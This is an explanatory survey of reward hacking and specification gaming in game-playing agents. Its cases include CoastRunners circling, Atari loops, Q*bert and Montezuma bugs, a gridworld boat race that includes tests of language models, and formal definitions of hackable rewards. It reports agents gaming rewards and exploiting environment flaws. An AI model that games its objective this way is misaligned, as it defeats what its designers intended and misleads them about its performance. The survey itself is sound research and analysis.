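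The bias can also make a method look better than it is. When the goal is to stay upright or alive, any reward that is always positive encourages the right behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that an agent may succeed because of the sign of the reward, regardless of what the classifier has learned about the expert. They add that a reward formula with a suitable bias can give good results even without expert recordings.

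Their remedy is to give the end of the episode a reward of its own. They treat it as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and they let the classifier judge whether the expert would have reached it. If r is the learned reward for each step in this state, ending the episode adds

γr/(1 − γ)

to the final step's reward. If the expert finishes quickly, ending the episode can earn a high reward, and if the expert keeps going, it can earn a low one. The designer no longer has to know in advance which kind of task it is.

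This remedy has a weakness in video games, where an episode can end in more than one way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that it can hinder learning when only some endings mean that the agent has completed the task. If the agent gets the same reward for being in the final state whether it crossed the finish line or crashed, it has to learn the difference from the steps that came before.

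### Death in theoretical agents

The fixed zero also matters in the mathematical theory of intelligent agents. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can build AIXI because its calculations are impossible to carry out in full, but researchers use it to prove general results about agents that maximise reward.

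Martin and colleagues defined death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations and takes no more actions. AIXI assigns probabilities to its possible next observations, and these may add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies before its next observation, so a total of 0.9 means a 0.1 chance of death. They proved that an agent with such a model acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward, although nobody has specified that reward.

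Two theorems follow for an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action with nonzero value. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death. If rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Both theorems hold because death has a value of zero, while staying alive has a positive value in the first case and a negative value in the second.

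Because death always counts as a reward of 0, shifting the other rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 turns death from the worst possible outcome into the best. Martin and colleagues found this surprising because such a shift makes no difference in the standard theory, where probabilities always add up to 1. If the designer instead includes death in the model as an explicit state, its reward can move with the others, and the shift no longer changes the agent's choice.

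They suggested that the effect might even serve as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it was able to, before it could become a danger to people. They called the proposal tentative and acknowledged that a suicidal agent would pose its own risk, since it would need a reasonably safe way to destroy itself.

AIXI does not know its environment in advance, and it cannot learn about death from experience. Each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the risk was never there, and its estimate of the chance of dying on its current course eventually falls to zero, even if the true chance is higher. It can still believe that a different action, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Agents in video games can learn from thousands of deaths how dying affects their reward, because the game restarts each time.

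## Why do agents circle for points instead of finishing?

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. In the 2016 OpenAI blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to get a high score in the game without finishing the race.

CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. Most people think the goal is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games and assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced.

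The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its circles to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it still earned more points than it would have by racing. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI reports in the post that the agent scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. This matters more than the 20% lead over human players that retellings usually repeat. Those players may have been trying to win the race rather than collect points, so beating their average does not prove that circling earns more points than racing. If no normal race can score as high as circling, then the score itself favours circling, and better racing would not have helped the agent. Clark and Amodei do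 not explain how they established the highest score possible in a normal race.

The post also leaves out the learning algorithm, discount factor, episode length, raw scores and number of training runs. It doesn't give the number of human players or their instructions, and it includes no code for the agent. It cites a research paper only for the general problem of faulty objectives. *Incident 65* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the post as the only report of the case. The published evidence is enough to show that an agent behaved this way, but not how often training led to the loop or how much the result depended on the settings.

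When Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind retold the case in 2020, they described the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to help the agent learn to finish the race. But in OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score.

How a designer could fix the problem depends on whether the targets provide a shaping reward or the only reward. A shaping reward is added to another reward, in this case one for finishing, so a designer who discovers the loop can remove the shaping reward and the agent is still rewarded for finishing. If the targets are the only source of reward, removing them leaves the agent with nothing to learn from, and the designer has to write a new objective.

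### When a loop beats the finish line

Circling can earn more points than finishing even when a game gives a large reward for finishing. Suppose a loop gives 3 points every 10 steps, while finishing the race takes 60 steps, gives 50 points and ends the episode. Without discounting, the better choice depends on the step cap. With a cap of 100 steps, circling earns 30 points and finishing earns 50. With a cap of 200 steps, circling earns 60. Circling becomes the better choice once the cap reaches 170 steps, which allows 17 lo
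rewards, or 51 points.

An agent could do better still by circling first and finishing just before time runs out. If each loop ends back at the start, an agent with 200 steps can complete 14 loops and then finish, for a total of 92 points. But it needs to know how much time is left, which the screen may not show. An agent that chooses its actions from the screen alone would then see the same screen after every loop, so unless it acts partly at random, it either finishes straight away or keeps circling until it reaches the cap.

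Discounting changes the comparison again:

| Discount factor | Finish | Loop, 100-step cap | Loop, 200-step cap | Loop, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 50 | 30 | 60 | no limit |
| 0.999 | 47.1 | 28.4 | 54.1 | 298.4 |
| 0.99 | 27.4 | 18.0 | 24.6 | 28.4 |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Discounting shrinks the prize for finishing, but it also shrinks the points from later loops. At γ = 0.95, the loop is worth more than finishing even with a 100-step cap, because the prize is 60 steps away and loses most of its value, while the first loop gives points after 10. With a 200-step cap, finishing is worth more at γ = 0.99, but the loop is worth more at γ = 0.999 and without discounting. With no cap, the loop at γ = 0.999 is worth about six times as much as finishing. Making the agent more far-sighted can therefore strengthen its preference for the loop.

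One obvious remedy is a larger prize. If a loop takes k steps and pays p points, and finishing takes n steps and pays F points, then finishing beats endless circling when

F × γⁿ > p × γᵏ/(1 − γᵏ)

In the example, the prize has to exceed about 52 points at γ = 0.99 and about 317 at γ = 0.999. Without discounting, it has to exceed 0.3 points for every step up to the cap, or 8,100 points for a 30-minute Atari episode at 15 actions per second.

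Reward clipping makes this remedy useless, because the prize for finishing and the reward for each loop both count as 1. With clipping and γ = 0.99, endless circling is worth about 17 times as much as finishing. OpenAI's post mentions neither clipping nor a bonus for finishing CoastRunners. If the game has no such bonus, a boat that finishes earns only the points from targets it hits on the way.

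### The bicycle and the theorem about shaping

Agents circled for reward well before CoastRunners. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. The agent learned both, but the work is now best known for an earlier failure. As researchers usually tell it, the agent at first earned a reward for riding towards the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles.

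An agent can gain points by circling if it is rewarded for approaching a goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose a bicycle rides in a circle 40 metres across, far from the goal. It gets 40 metres closer during half of each lap and moves 40 metres away during the other half. At one point per metre of approach, it gains 40 points per lap and ends up where it began. If it also lost one point per metre when moving away, it would gain nothing from the lap.

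Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this kind of repair into a general rule. They traced several well-known bugs in reward shaping to rewards that break the rule. To follow it, the designer first gives every state of the game a number, called its potential and written Φ. For the bicycle, the potential could be the distance to the goal with a minus sign, so that it rises as the bicycle gets closer. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is then

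F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, this is simply the change in potential. A trip from A to B to C and back to A earns

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the rewards cancel. The same happens on a closed loop of any length.

With discounting, a single lap need not come to exactly zero, but the shaping rewards still cannot favour one policy over another. The first step earns γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second step counts γ times as much, so it adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel. After n steps, all that remains is

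γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the agent runs forever and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. Shaping then changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The change is the same for a policy that circles and one that rides straight to the goal, so shaping doesn't change which is better.

If the episode ends, the first term depends on the final state. The designer can remove this dependence by giving the final state a potential of zero. Otherwise, the shaping reward may favour some endings over others, much as a step penalty can favour an early death.

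*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a reward may still work in practice, but without knowing more about the environment, the designer has no general guarantee that it will. Ng and colleagues also gave methods for choosing potentials, based on the distance to a goal and on completed subgoals.

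If CoastRunners works as DeepMind describes, a designer could apply the theorem by replacing the reward for hitting targets with one based on a potential that rises as the boat gets closer to the finish. Circling in the lagoon would then earn nothing overall, and the reward for finishing would determine how the agent plays.

Under OpenAI's description, the theorem does not help, because it guarantees that the best policy under the original reward is still best after shaping. If the original reward is the game's score and circling earns the most points, circling remains the best policy. In the example with γ = 0.99 and no cap, the loop is worth 28.4 points and finishing is worth 27.4. Potential-based shaping changes both totals by the same amount, so the loop stays one point ahead. Good shaping might even help the agent find the loop sooner.

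Shaping can still be useful if good play would score higher than the loop but the agent has not discovered how to play well. This seems to be true of several Atari games.

### Loops in Atari games

Toromanoff and colleagues trained agents on 61 Atari games with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and with Rainbow-IQN, their own improvement on Rainbow. In some games, the agent quickly found a loop that gave a small, steady reward and kept repeating it throughout training. In Bank Heist, for example, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus over and over until time ran out. The researchers found very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

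They describe these loops as suboptimal, and the Bank Heist agent scored poorly. Far better policies clearly exist, since the human world record they list for the game is 82,058 points. The agent missed most of the points available to it, whereas OpenAI's boat scored more by circling than it could have in any normal race. The two agents look alike on video, but a better learning algorithm might stop the Bank Heist agent from looping, while the boat would probably keep circling.

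In Kangaroo, the agent collects easy rewards on the first level and never tries to reach the next one. Toromanoff and colleagues blame this mainly on poor exploration, and they suspect that reward clipping makes it worse.

Enemies that keep reappearing can supply points repeatedly, as the targets in CoastRunners do. The Alien agent described earlier killed enemies where they appear. The three Alien runs by Chrabaszcz and colleagues averaged 5,879, 5,331 and 4,581 points. Toromanoff and colleagues list 7,128 points for the usual human baseline, which they consider a beginner's level, and 251,916 for the world record. The test conditions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that waiting for enemies was far from the best way to score.

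In the earlier example, a shorter step cap was enough to make finishing the better choice. But in Bank Heist, if good play already earns more than the loop within the cap, a shorter cap would lower the looping agent's score without giving it any new reason to leave the loop.

Toromanoff and colleagues measured the cap's effect on scores by testing Rainbow-IQN with different time limits. The table gives its scores as percentages of the human world records:

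| Time limit | Median score | Mean score | Games above the world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| No limit (100 hours in practice) | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

The median barely moves, so in a typical game the extra time added little to the score. The mean rises much more because of a few games in which the agent can keep playing almost indefinitely. In Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN was still scoring after 100 hours, and the researchers counted such scores as 200% of the record.

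Very long episodes may also make it harder for an agent to escape a loop during training. One hundred hours of play is 21.6 million frames, so a standard training run of 200 million frames fits only about nine such episodes. An agent that circles through all of them rarely restarts the game and has few chances to try another route. Toromanoff and colleagues did not test this effect, and they had good reasons to remove the cap on episode length, including fairer comparison with human records.

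### A boat race on a grid

In CoastRunners and the Atari games, researchers can't tell from the score that an agent is circling, so they have to watch it play. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of very simple games that give the agent a reward and separately measure how well it does the intended task. The agent never sees this second measure, called the performance measure.

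One of these games is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent steers a boat around a square track that has four arrow tiles pointing clockwise. It gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 point per step. An episode lasts 100 steps. The hidden performance measure is clockwise movement minus counter-clockwise movement, so it rises only if the boat makes progress around the track.

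The agent can also step onto an arrow tile, step back and repeat. The track has eight cells, four with arrows and four without, so the rewards are easy to compare. On a proper lap, the boat alternates between arrow tiles and plain tiles. It earns 3 − 1 = 2 points for entering an arrow tile and −1 for entering a plain one. If it moves back and forth instead, it earns 2 points for stepping onto the arrow and −1 for stepping off it. Either way, the sequence is

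+2, −1, +2, −1, …

and the total after 100 steps is 50 points. Because the two sequences are identical at every step, no discount factor and no step cap can make the agent prefer laps. The gridworld differs from CoastRunners in this respect, since OpenAI's boat earned more by circling than it could have earned by racing.

Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on the game: Rainbow and A2C, a close relative of the A3C method described earlier. They trained each agent 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Both learned to earn a high reward by moving back and forth instead of completing the race, and did badly on the hidden measure. One likely reason they settled on this policy, when laps earn the same reward, is that it is easier to learn, since the agent needs to know the right action in only two cells rather than eight.

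Leike and colleagues point out that the reward in this game is not potential-based. A potential-based reward would remove the incentive to move back and forth. But if the potential depends only on the boat's position, the rewards over a full lap also cancel, because the lap ends where it began. The designer would still need a separate reward for completed laps. A potential that rises with the number of laps could then guide the agent towards them.

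Researchers still use the boat race. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) starts from ten well-behaved agents and applies a method that looks for the exploit. The researchers trained these agents on the hidden measure, because an agent trained on the visible reward discovers the exploit by itself. The agents were small networks with 15,749 parameters, so the behaviour does not require a large model.

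In the original game, the agent earns nothing for entering an arrow tile in the wrong direction. It moves backwards only so that it can enter the tile in the right direction again. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the race to test whether language-model agents can discover hidden safety objectives, incorrectly describes the exploit as using the arrow tiles in the wrong direction.

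### Language models on the same track

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave the boat race to four language models that had not been trained on it. Each model received the grid as text, the available actions and a history of four steps. The prompt did not explain the goal or the rewards. The researchers shortened the episodes to 50 steps and ran 100 of them for each model.

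The table compares their averages with two calculated policies, assuming that each clockwise move counts for one point on the hidden measure.

| Policy or model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth loop (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
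| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed the track and played almost perfectly. In one episode that Çağatan and Zhao show in detail, GPT-5-mini, by contrast, began moving back and forth between two cells after step 36 and continued to the end, even though its written reasoning mentioned that it had been oscillating. When the researchers let it reason at greater length, its average hidden performance rose to 21.2, still well below that of Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

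Çağatan and Zhao treat the two-cell loop as reward hacking. The averages only partly support this, because a model that exploited the loop throughout would have earned 25 points of visible reward, but GPT-5-mini averaged 9.4. The model that completed laps did better on both measures, so looping gave GPT-5-mini no advantage. It may have been confused about the game rather than pursuing points.

To test whether the missing instructions were the cause, they also told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, which raised its hidden performance from −9.1 to 22.0. They call its play without that instruction a clear exploit, but it lost almost 20 points of visible reward per episode, so it was not exploiting the reward. It seems more likely that the model did not know what to do.

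The training experiments are closer to the classic cases. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller language models directly on the visible reward in their gridworlds, the gap between visible reward and hidden performance widened. They attribute this to a failure of exploration, in which the models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding strategy and settled on it before discovering a safer one.

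## Is exploiting a game a fault in the objective, a failure of learning, or good play?

Games allow pausing, dying and circling, even if their designers never expected anyone to score that way. Some agents have gone further and exploited bugs to gain points or survive.

### Points from a broken game

Besides the policy that jumps off the platforms, Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved a Q\*bert policy that completes the first level and then hops between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the game does not move on to the second level, but the platforms start to blink and the agent collects close to a million points before the episode reaches its cap of 25,000 steps.

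The policy triggered the bug in only some games. In 22 of 30 tests, the same network scored low after a slightly different start. This explains the run's strange published result, an average of 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. If eight games earned about 970,000 points each and the other 22 about 6,000, the average would be about 263,000 and the standard deviation about 430,000.

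Only one of the six training runs found the bug. The other two runs with the same evolution strategy scored far lower, and three runs with a different strategy scored no more than 12,775 points. The policy that found the bug averages almost sixteen times the score of the next best policy, which averages 16,673 points, but it probably scores lower in most individual games. The training method ranked each altered network by its score in a single episode, so one lucky episode with a score of a million was enough to put a network at the top.

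Warren Davis, who worked on the arcade version of Q\*bert, told the BBC that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right", according to Silicon UK's *'Evolutionary' AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive*. He said he did not expect the arcade version to do the same. The agent was playing the Atari 2600 version, so his comment supports calling the behaviour a bug but does not explain it.

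Montezuma's Revenge has several bugs that are easy to confuse. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent using one recorded game. The agent first practised from a point near the end of the recording, and the starting point moved back whenever at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score from there. The trained agent scored 74,500 points, against 71,500 in the recording. Partway through its game, a bug made a key reappear, and the agent used the key to take a different route.

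This may not have been a bug. The paper calls it "a feature of the game that was unknown to us" and explains that enough time had passed for the key to return. OpenAI's notes on the code instead describe the agent as exploiting a flaw in the emulator. A test on the original console could settle this. Either way, the paper attributes the higher score to extra diamonds, so the key did not give the agent an endless supply of points.

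A bug called the "treasure room curse" provides an endless supply of gems worth 1,000 points each. The treasure room is the last room of a level, and the game normally moves the player on after a while, but a particular sequence of actions keeps the player there as gems keep appearing. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes a search method that found this sequence. The method saves the game whenever it reaches a new kind of screen, then returns to saved positions and takes random actions from there. If it reaches a familiar kind of screen with a higher score, it replaces the old route with the new one.

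The researchers ran this search 100 times, and 57 runs completed the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used the bug. The researchers removed such routes before training a neural network on the rest, because they did not want the bug to inflate their scores.

Bugs can also lower an agent's score. *First return, then explore* (2020), which continues this work, reports that the score in Montezuma's Revenge returns to zero after a million points, and that the ALE records this as a reward of −1 million. With this bug, an agent just below a million would do best to stop scoring, so the researchers fixed it. They also describe an agent that learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster, since losing a life carried no penalty. The agent often reached the treasure room on its last life, and another bug in the ALE's version of the game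 then stopped it from advancing to the next level.

### An agent that exploited its own simulator

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber deliberately trained an agent in an imperfect copy of a task from the shooting game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs from across a room, and the agent earns one point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained neural networks to predict what would happen next, including whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, using only these predictions.

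In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. It could do this partly because it received the simulator's internal state as an input, as if a player could read the game engine's memory.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the predictions are. The table shows how long the controller survived after training at different temperatures:

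| Temperature | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful for the real game. Making the simulator more random made its errors harder to exploit, but too much randomness made the task too hard to learn.

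The first row is a weaker example of exploitation than it appears. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters fail to shoot no matter what the agent does. The simulator had removed the danger the controller was meant to learn to avoid, so the controller did not need to find a trick.

### Is the reward wrong, or the game?

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems. It distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that exploit a flawed environment. Two of the cases come from one research project, in which agents controlled soldiers in small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

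In one case, agents earned rewards for damaging an enemy's health or shield. Some enemies had shields that recovered over time. Instead of killing these enemies, the agents let the shields recover and attacked again. Dharna and colleagues attributed this behavior to the reward.

In the other case, the agents were leaving the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over their soldiers and fought well, so rewards rose and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment, because the researchers fixed it by changing what happens at the boundary. They add that it would have counted as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving. The same behaviour can therefore get either label, depending on how the researchers fix it.

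A more useful question is whether any repair was needed. There are three common answers, and each explains some of the cases well.

### The designers specified the wrong thing

Krakovna and colleagues blame specification gaming on a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. An agent that circles for points has maximised the reward it was given. On this view, a better learning algorithm may not help, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

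The view also covers bugs. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption that the designer made about the game, perhaps unconsciously. Anyone who uses the Q\*bert score as a reward assumes that it rises only when the player does something the game's developers meant to reward.

In some cases, researchers changed only the objective and the behaviour stopped, which is good evidence for this view. Dharna and colleagues describe one from Pokémon Red, in which a programmer named Whidden rewarded an agent for finding new screens. The agent left the first room as intended but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where animated water, flowers and people walking past kept producing slightly different screens. After Whidden required a screen to differ more before it counted as new, the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

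But fixing the behavior by changing the reward does not prove that the reward was at fault. A bonus for serving might get the Tennis agent that never serves to start serving, even though winning already scores higher than standing still. Krakovna and colleagues also define the specification so broadly that almost any failure can be called the designers' mistake.

### The optimiser got stuck

If ordinary good play would earn more than the exploit, the objective already favours good play and the agent has failed to find it. Several famous cases are like this, including the loop in Bank Heist and the refusal to serve in Tennis.

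In the racing game Enduro, agents can get stuck without reward hacking. Most of the policies that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved kept the car in the middle of the road and accelerated, bouncing back whenever it hit a rival. This strategy is easy to find and scores much better than random driving, so small changes rarely improve on it. The researchers believe this makes it hard for an evolution strategy to escape. The same explanation applies to the agent in Bank Heist.

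This view has a practical advantage: researchers can test it without deciding what a game is really about. They can keep the objective fixed, improve the search and see whether the behaviour goes away. Adding the exploration bonus that raised scores in Road Runner was a partial test of this kind.

However, an agent that escapes one exploit does not always go on to do the intended task. In Q\*bert, an evolved policy that stopped baiting the enemy could earn far more points from the blinking platforms, still without completing levels. In Montezuma's Revenge, only searches that played well enough to reach the treasure room could discover the bug there.

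### The agent played well

A third answer is that exploiting a game is good play. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Skilled agents dig a hole through one side of the wall and send the ball through it, which earns many points in a short time, and researchers admire this strategy. Chrabaszcz and colleagues note that their best Breakout policy resembles the best strategies found by reinforcement learning. But the policy was about as unreliable as their exploit of the Q\*bert bug. It lost quickly in some test games, and the most successful Breakout run averaged 105.7 points with a standard deviation of 158.

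The tunnel and the Q\*bert bug are both surprising ways to earn points quickly. If the score is the goal, it is hard to see why one should count as skill and the other as cheating. Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent uses a loophole, and specification gaming is a good sign. They place such behaviour on a spectrum with Move 37, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts, and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

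People also exploit games, like the speedrunners who pause Tetris to get the piece they want. In the TASVideos discussion *AI learning exploits*, a member described unexpected behaviour by AI as fairly common "but goal-aligned". Ha and Schmidhuber compare their controller to children who discover unlimited lives in a video game, and say such players may miss the chance to learn the skills the game was meant to require.

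The comparison with people has a limit. A speedrunner knows the ordinary goal of the game and chooses a different one, whereas the agent has only its reward. The tunnel also removes bricks, which is the goal of Breakout, while making platforms blink does not complete any levels. Seeing this difference requires knowing what the games are about, because the scores do not show it.

Researchers are inconsistent about which points should count. *Go-Explore* excluded routes that used the treasure room curse. Salimans and Chen kept the reappearing key in their reported result, although OpenAI's own notes describe it as a flaw. In both cases, someone had to decide what a fair score was, because that can't be determined from the score itself.

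### A formal definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, replace this judgement with a comparison between two reward functions. One is the true reward, which expresses what the designers want, and the other is the proxy. Write J₁(π) for the average return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

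J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π′ to π improves the proxy but worsens the true result. If the policies under consideration include no such pair, the rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 point and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a worse choice above a better one, even though it ignores the kitchen.

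That second result holds only if the robot always makes the same choice. If it can also choose at random, cleaning only the attic, one day in ten, earns an average of 0.1 under both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 under the proxy but 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackable proxies are almost unavoidable. Across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

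The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it, with later rewards discounted. One can picture policies as points on a map and each reward function as an even slope across it. If the slopes of two reward functions rise in different directions, some step goes up one and down the other. Random policies fill in the gaps on the map, so there is always a policy where such a step ends. With a finite number of policies, there may be none. For that case, Skalse and colleagues prove that a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently.

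The set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies each contain enough policies for the impossibility result to apply, so restricting attention to either set does not avoid it.

A racing game shows why this matters for learning. Suppose finishing earns 100 points, circling earns 60 and doing nothing earns 0, and suppose that the designers care only about how often the agent finishes:

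| Policy | Score | Races finished |
|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 100 | 100% |
| Circle | 60 | 0% |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% |
| Finish half the time, otherwise earn nothing | 50 | 50% |

Among the first three policies, a worse one never scores higher than a better one. Adding a beginner who finishes half the time makes the score hackable, because circling earns more points than the beginner does. A perfect optimiser would still finish every race. The definition therefore covers both bad objectives and objectives that mislead only agents that have not yet learned to play well, without distinguishing between them.

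Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward does not guarantee hacking. A single pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no learning method would find the bad policy. A policy with a low proxy reward and a high true reward also counts as evidence of hackability, although an agent that optimises the proxy is unlikely to find it.

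Applying the definition requires someone to state the true reward. If the true reward in Q\*bert is the score, it is identical to the proxy, and the million points from blinking platforms are an excellent result, but if it is the number of levels completed, the same policy is clearly reward hacking. The formal definition alone therefore cannot determine whether an agent played well. A few experiments avoid this problem, such as the gridworld boat race, which has a hidden performance measure, and *World Models*, which tests the agent in the real game. For most commercial games, nobody wrote down a true reward before the agent found its exploit.

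### Sorting the cases

A perfect optimiser is an imaginary agent that always finds the policy with the highest return under the stated objective, including its discount factor and step cap. Asking what it would do separates faults in the objective from failures of learning:

| Behaviour | Intended task | Would a perfect optimiser still do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing Tetris before a loss | Clear lines and keep playing | Probably not, since good play would raise more of the inferred values |
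| Dying on level 1 of Road Runner | Progress through the levels | Probably not, though researchers disagree |
| Baiting the enemy in Q\*bert | Complete levels | Probably not, since the blinking platforms appear to pay more |
| Making the platforms blink in Q\*bert | Complete levels | Probably |
| Circling in CoastRunners | Finish the race quickly | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Stepping back and forth in the gridworld boat race | Complete laps | Possibly, since laps earn the same reward |
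| Repeating one bonus in Bank Heist | Keep robbing banks | No, since good play earns far more |
| Refusing to serve in Tennis | Win the match | No |
| Staying in Montezuma's treasure room | Advance through the levels | Probably, if the game lasts long enough |
| Letting shields recover in StarCraft II | Defeat the enemy | Yes, by the researchers' account |
| Extinguishing fireballs in simulated Doom | Survive in the real game | Possibly in the simulator, but it would not work in the real game |
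| Digging a tunnel in Breakout | Clear the wall | Probably, and it serves the intended task |

If an agent exploits a game when the intended play would earn more reward, the first thing to improve is the learning method. If the exploit does earn more and the intended task suffers, the designers need a different objective or a corrected game. Breakout shows that an exploit that earns more reward is not in itself a fault.

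Several answers are only probable because nobody knows the best possible score. The Tetris case is especially uncertain because the program inferred its own objective. The answers could also change with the settings. For example, a shorter step cap would reduce the points an agent could collect in the treasure room.

### How good is the evidence?

Much of what people know about these cases comes from collections of anecdotes. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts, which they describe as fact-checked, from researchers who work with simulated evolution. They say such stories rarely fit into an ordinary scientific paper and usually circulate only among specialists. Krakovna's list had about 60 examples by 2020, drawn from earlier lists and other researchers' contributions. *AI Finds A Way* contains 26 cases, 16 of which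 are new accounts by the scientists involved, and it marks direct quotations and lists the source of each case.

Even with a first-hand account, the order of events in the StarCraft experiments is unclear. Dharna and colleagues say the agents escaped from the battlefield after the researchers had fixed the shield problem. The researcher they quote places the escape in "the first experiments", before the team used intermediate rewards. The two statements may be compatible.

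Details also change as stories spread. OpenAI's boat hit targets, but in the paper by Skalse and colleagues it collects "powerups". Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, which appears to be a mistake because OpenAI does not call it one in its post. MIT Technology Review, in *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* (2018), wrote that planned suicide allowed the Q\*bert agent to progress through the game, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the agent stopped trying to complete the level.

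Even if accurate, the anecdotes would not show how common the behaviour is. People submit stories because they are surprising, and have little reason to report an agent that plays normally or fails in a dull way. If researchers trained 10,000 game agents, there would be 100 stories to collect if 1% of the agents found an exploit, and 5,000 if half did. A list of 26 or 60 cases is compatible with either rate. Dharna and colleagues may be right to conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI, but their collection cannot establish it.

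The original experiments rarely fill this gap. Salimans and Chen needed 128 graphics processors for two weeks to train their agent and could not measure how consistent the result was across runs. Ha and Schmidhuber write that the monsters never fired during "some rollouts", without saying how many. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition for the dungeon game NetHack stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of pursuing the game's final goal, but give no number.

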